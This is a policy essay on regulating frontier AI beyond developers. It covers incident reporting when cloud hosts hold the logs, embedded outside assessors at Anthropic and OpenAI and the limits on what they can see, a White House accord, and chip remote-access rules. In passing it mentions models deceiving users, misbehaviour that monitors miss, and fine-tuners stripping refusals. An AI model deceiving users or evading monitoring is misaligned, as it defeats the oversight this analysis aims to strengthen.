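California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included a separate test for fine-tuners. It would have covered anyone who fine-tuned an already covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the California State Assembly. Like the EU's one-third guideline, this test would not have covered Birch, but Birch could at least have worked that out from its own records. New York could fix the problem more easily than by passing another bill, because its Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act.

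### Incidents on a partner's platform

In California, a frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* involving one of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and injuries resulting from the theft of a model's weights or from losing control of a model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York will also require developers to report safety incidents, within 72 hours.

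Both deadlines depend on what the developer knows. Suppose that on March 1 a model running on a cloud company's platform carries out a cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage. The cloud company's staff find the evidence in their logs on March 3, but its lawyers don't tell the developer until March 20. The developer then has until March 23 to report to New York and until April 4 to report to California. Even if it meets both deadlines, California might not learn of the model's role until 34 days after the attack.

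The cloud company broke neither law by waiting, because it didn't train the model. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. California lets members of the public report incidents, so the cloud company could have reported this one, but its lawyers might have advised against admitting that its platform had hosted the attack.

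If the cloud company had never told the developer, the developer might have had nothing to report. This could easily happen on Bedrock or on a classified network, where Anthropic can't read the prompts. A prosecutor could argue that a developer "discovers" what it would have found with reasonable effort, but that argument is hard to make when the developer has promised its customers not to look. A developer that has the transcripts can find incidents later. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed break-ins at three organizations that the company had found only by reviewing its models' old test transcripts.

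A developer can use its contract with the cloud company to require prompt notice. If the cloud company ignores the clause, the developer can sue it, but the state can't fine it under either law.

### What embedded assessors can inspect

Regulators mostly see what developers choose to report. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies and examine some of the evidence themselves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives as the main reason that testing the finished model comes too late to catch dangers that arise during training or internal use, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and monitoring as on the model.

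On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was receiving "employee-like access". The team has company equipment and desks. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

| Assessor | What it can inspect | Limits on what it can publish |
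|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk team can | Anthropic can't block a report, but can require redactions in set categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, for four months | As above; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
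| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about internal-only models |

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will instead help monitor and debug a training run, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a company that helps fix a training run is poorly placed to audit it.

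OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce isn't taking payment, and its complete, unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

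NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

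The lack of internal messages makes it much harder to determine who controlled a model. Transcripts and monitoring records can show that the model misbehaved and that a monitor missed it, but they rarely show that a manager saw the warning and launched the model anyway. When Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure, its reviewers got much of their information from internal emails and messages.

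Redactions have already limited what outsiders can learn from METR's work. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose these redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

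Liam Byrne, the UK member of Parliament who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, then asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on December 4. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The request is reasonable, because the danger Anthropic described comes from publication. For now, six people at METR, a nonprofit, have seen the evidence because METR has a contract with Anthropic. The elected committee responsible for scrutinizing AI has no such contract, so it has not seen that evidence.

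### Customers and governments mostly fall outside

The assessors will learn much less about what happens after a model leaves its developer. In the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) writes that Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of its models from METR. Anthropic's reason for withholding the architecture is that evaluators also work with other companies, as METR does with OpenAI. The case for withholding customer data is stronger, since hospitals and banks never agreed to show their prompts to METR.

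OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. They could show that a model tends to deceive its users, but they aren't designed to check whether a particular bank or ministry noticed.

Government use of the model is even harder to review, because Anthropic has no prompts from the Department of War's own systems to show METR. METR could examine how Anthropic trained and tested the model before delivery, but anyone who wanted to know how the department used it would need the department's permission.

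The same would be true of models on Bedrock or in Microsoft's catalogue whenever the cloud company holds the records. Apollo argues that risk depends on the procedures around a model. If so, it also depends on the cloud company's procedures, but these assessors have agreements only with developers.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Anthropic notes that the commitments include working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On December 3, the White House set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls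 are due by January 31, 2027.

The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although they run some of the most widely used platforms for other companies' models. Google also runs such a platform, but it is included as one of the leading developers. A company that fine-tunes a signatory's model or builds a product on it has not promised anything itself.

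The commitments are voluntary, so even the six companies have only promised to follow them. The deadlines also weaken the commitments, because companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor that started work in December could check whether a company follows its own rules, but would have no common standard for judging whether those rules were good enough.

OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as part of keeping its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But a six-week study of selected tests is much more limited than an audit of a company's internal controls, in which the auditor would normally decide what to sample and could report that management had withheld records.

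### Who is using the data centre

One federal rule extends beyond the developer. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to another Morrison Foerster alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Earlier controls concentrated on where the chips went, so Chinese laboratories could rent Nvidia chips in a third country without importing any.

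Regulators now have to find out who uses a data centre as well as who owns it. Suppose an operator in Malaysia leases 6,000 chips to a cloud reseller in Singapore. The reseller rents them to five start-ups, three of which belong to the same laboratory in Beijing. The operator's contract and access logs identify only the reseller, so an inspector could not learn from them that the Beijing laboratory was choosing what to train. The inspector would need the reseller's customer list and the start-ups' ownership records, and might have to obtain them in two or three countries.

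The proposal to check customers' identities as banks do would help here. A data centre that asked only its direct customer would identify the reseller in Singapore but not the customer in Beijing. To identify both, it would have to require the reseller to ask the same questions and pass on the answers, much as US government contracts require suppliers to pass duties on to their subcontractors. Customers could still lie, but they could then be prosecuted for giving false answers.

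The rule also shows how much power a host can have over a model it had no part in designing. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. The sources have an interest in the outcome, but their forecast suggests that companies renting out computing power are more than passive suppliers.

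### Developers alone, or the whole chain

The case for regulating only developers is largely practical. Very few companies can train a model with 10²⁶ operations, so a state can identify them and employ enough experts to deal with them. A developer can also fix a dangerous ability once, before release, while each customer would have to find and contain it separately. A fine-tuner with a dozen staff has no safe way to test whether a model can help design a pathogen. If the law put the same duty on everyone, each company might assume another was doing the work, as the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed tended to do.

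However, a developer can't report what it can't see or control what it has given away. A fine-tuner can remove a model's refusals with far less training than it would take to reach any computation threshold. The customer, not the developer, connects a model to a bank's payment system or a power company's switches. Even the safest model available could cause a disaster if a customer gave it the wrong permissions and nobody monitored it.

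Duties on hosts also have drawbacks. A cloud company that must look for catastrophic misuse has to read more of its customers' traffic, including that of lawyers, doctors and journalists. It may also report every doubtful case to protect itself, which would make the few reports that matter harder to find.

A narrower duty would avoid most of this. The law could require a host that already knows of a critical safety incident to tell the state and the developer within 72 hours, and to keep the relevant logs. In the cyberattack example, the state and the developer would both have known by March 6. The host wouldn't have to monitor anything new. The burden would also fall on few companies, because a handful of cloud platforms host most commercial use of frontier models.

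There are far more fine-tuners and large users than developers, so giving them all the same duties as developers would be wasteful. It would be better to base fine-tuners' duties on what they do to the model than on how much computation they use. Someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and releases the result should answer for that version, even if the training took only an afternoon. Large users often have regulators already, and a banking or energy regulator is better placed than an AI office to ask who gave a model access to payment systems or grid switches.
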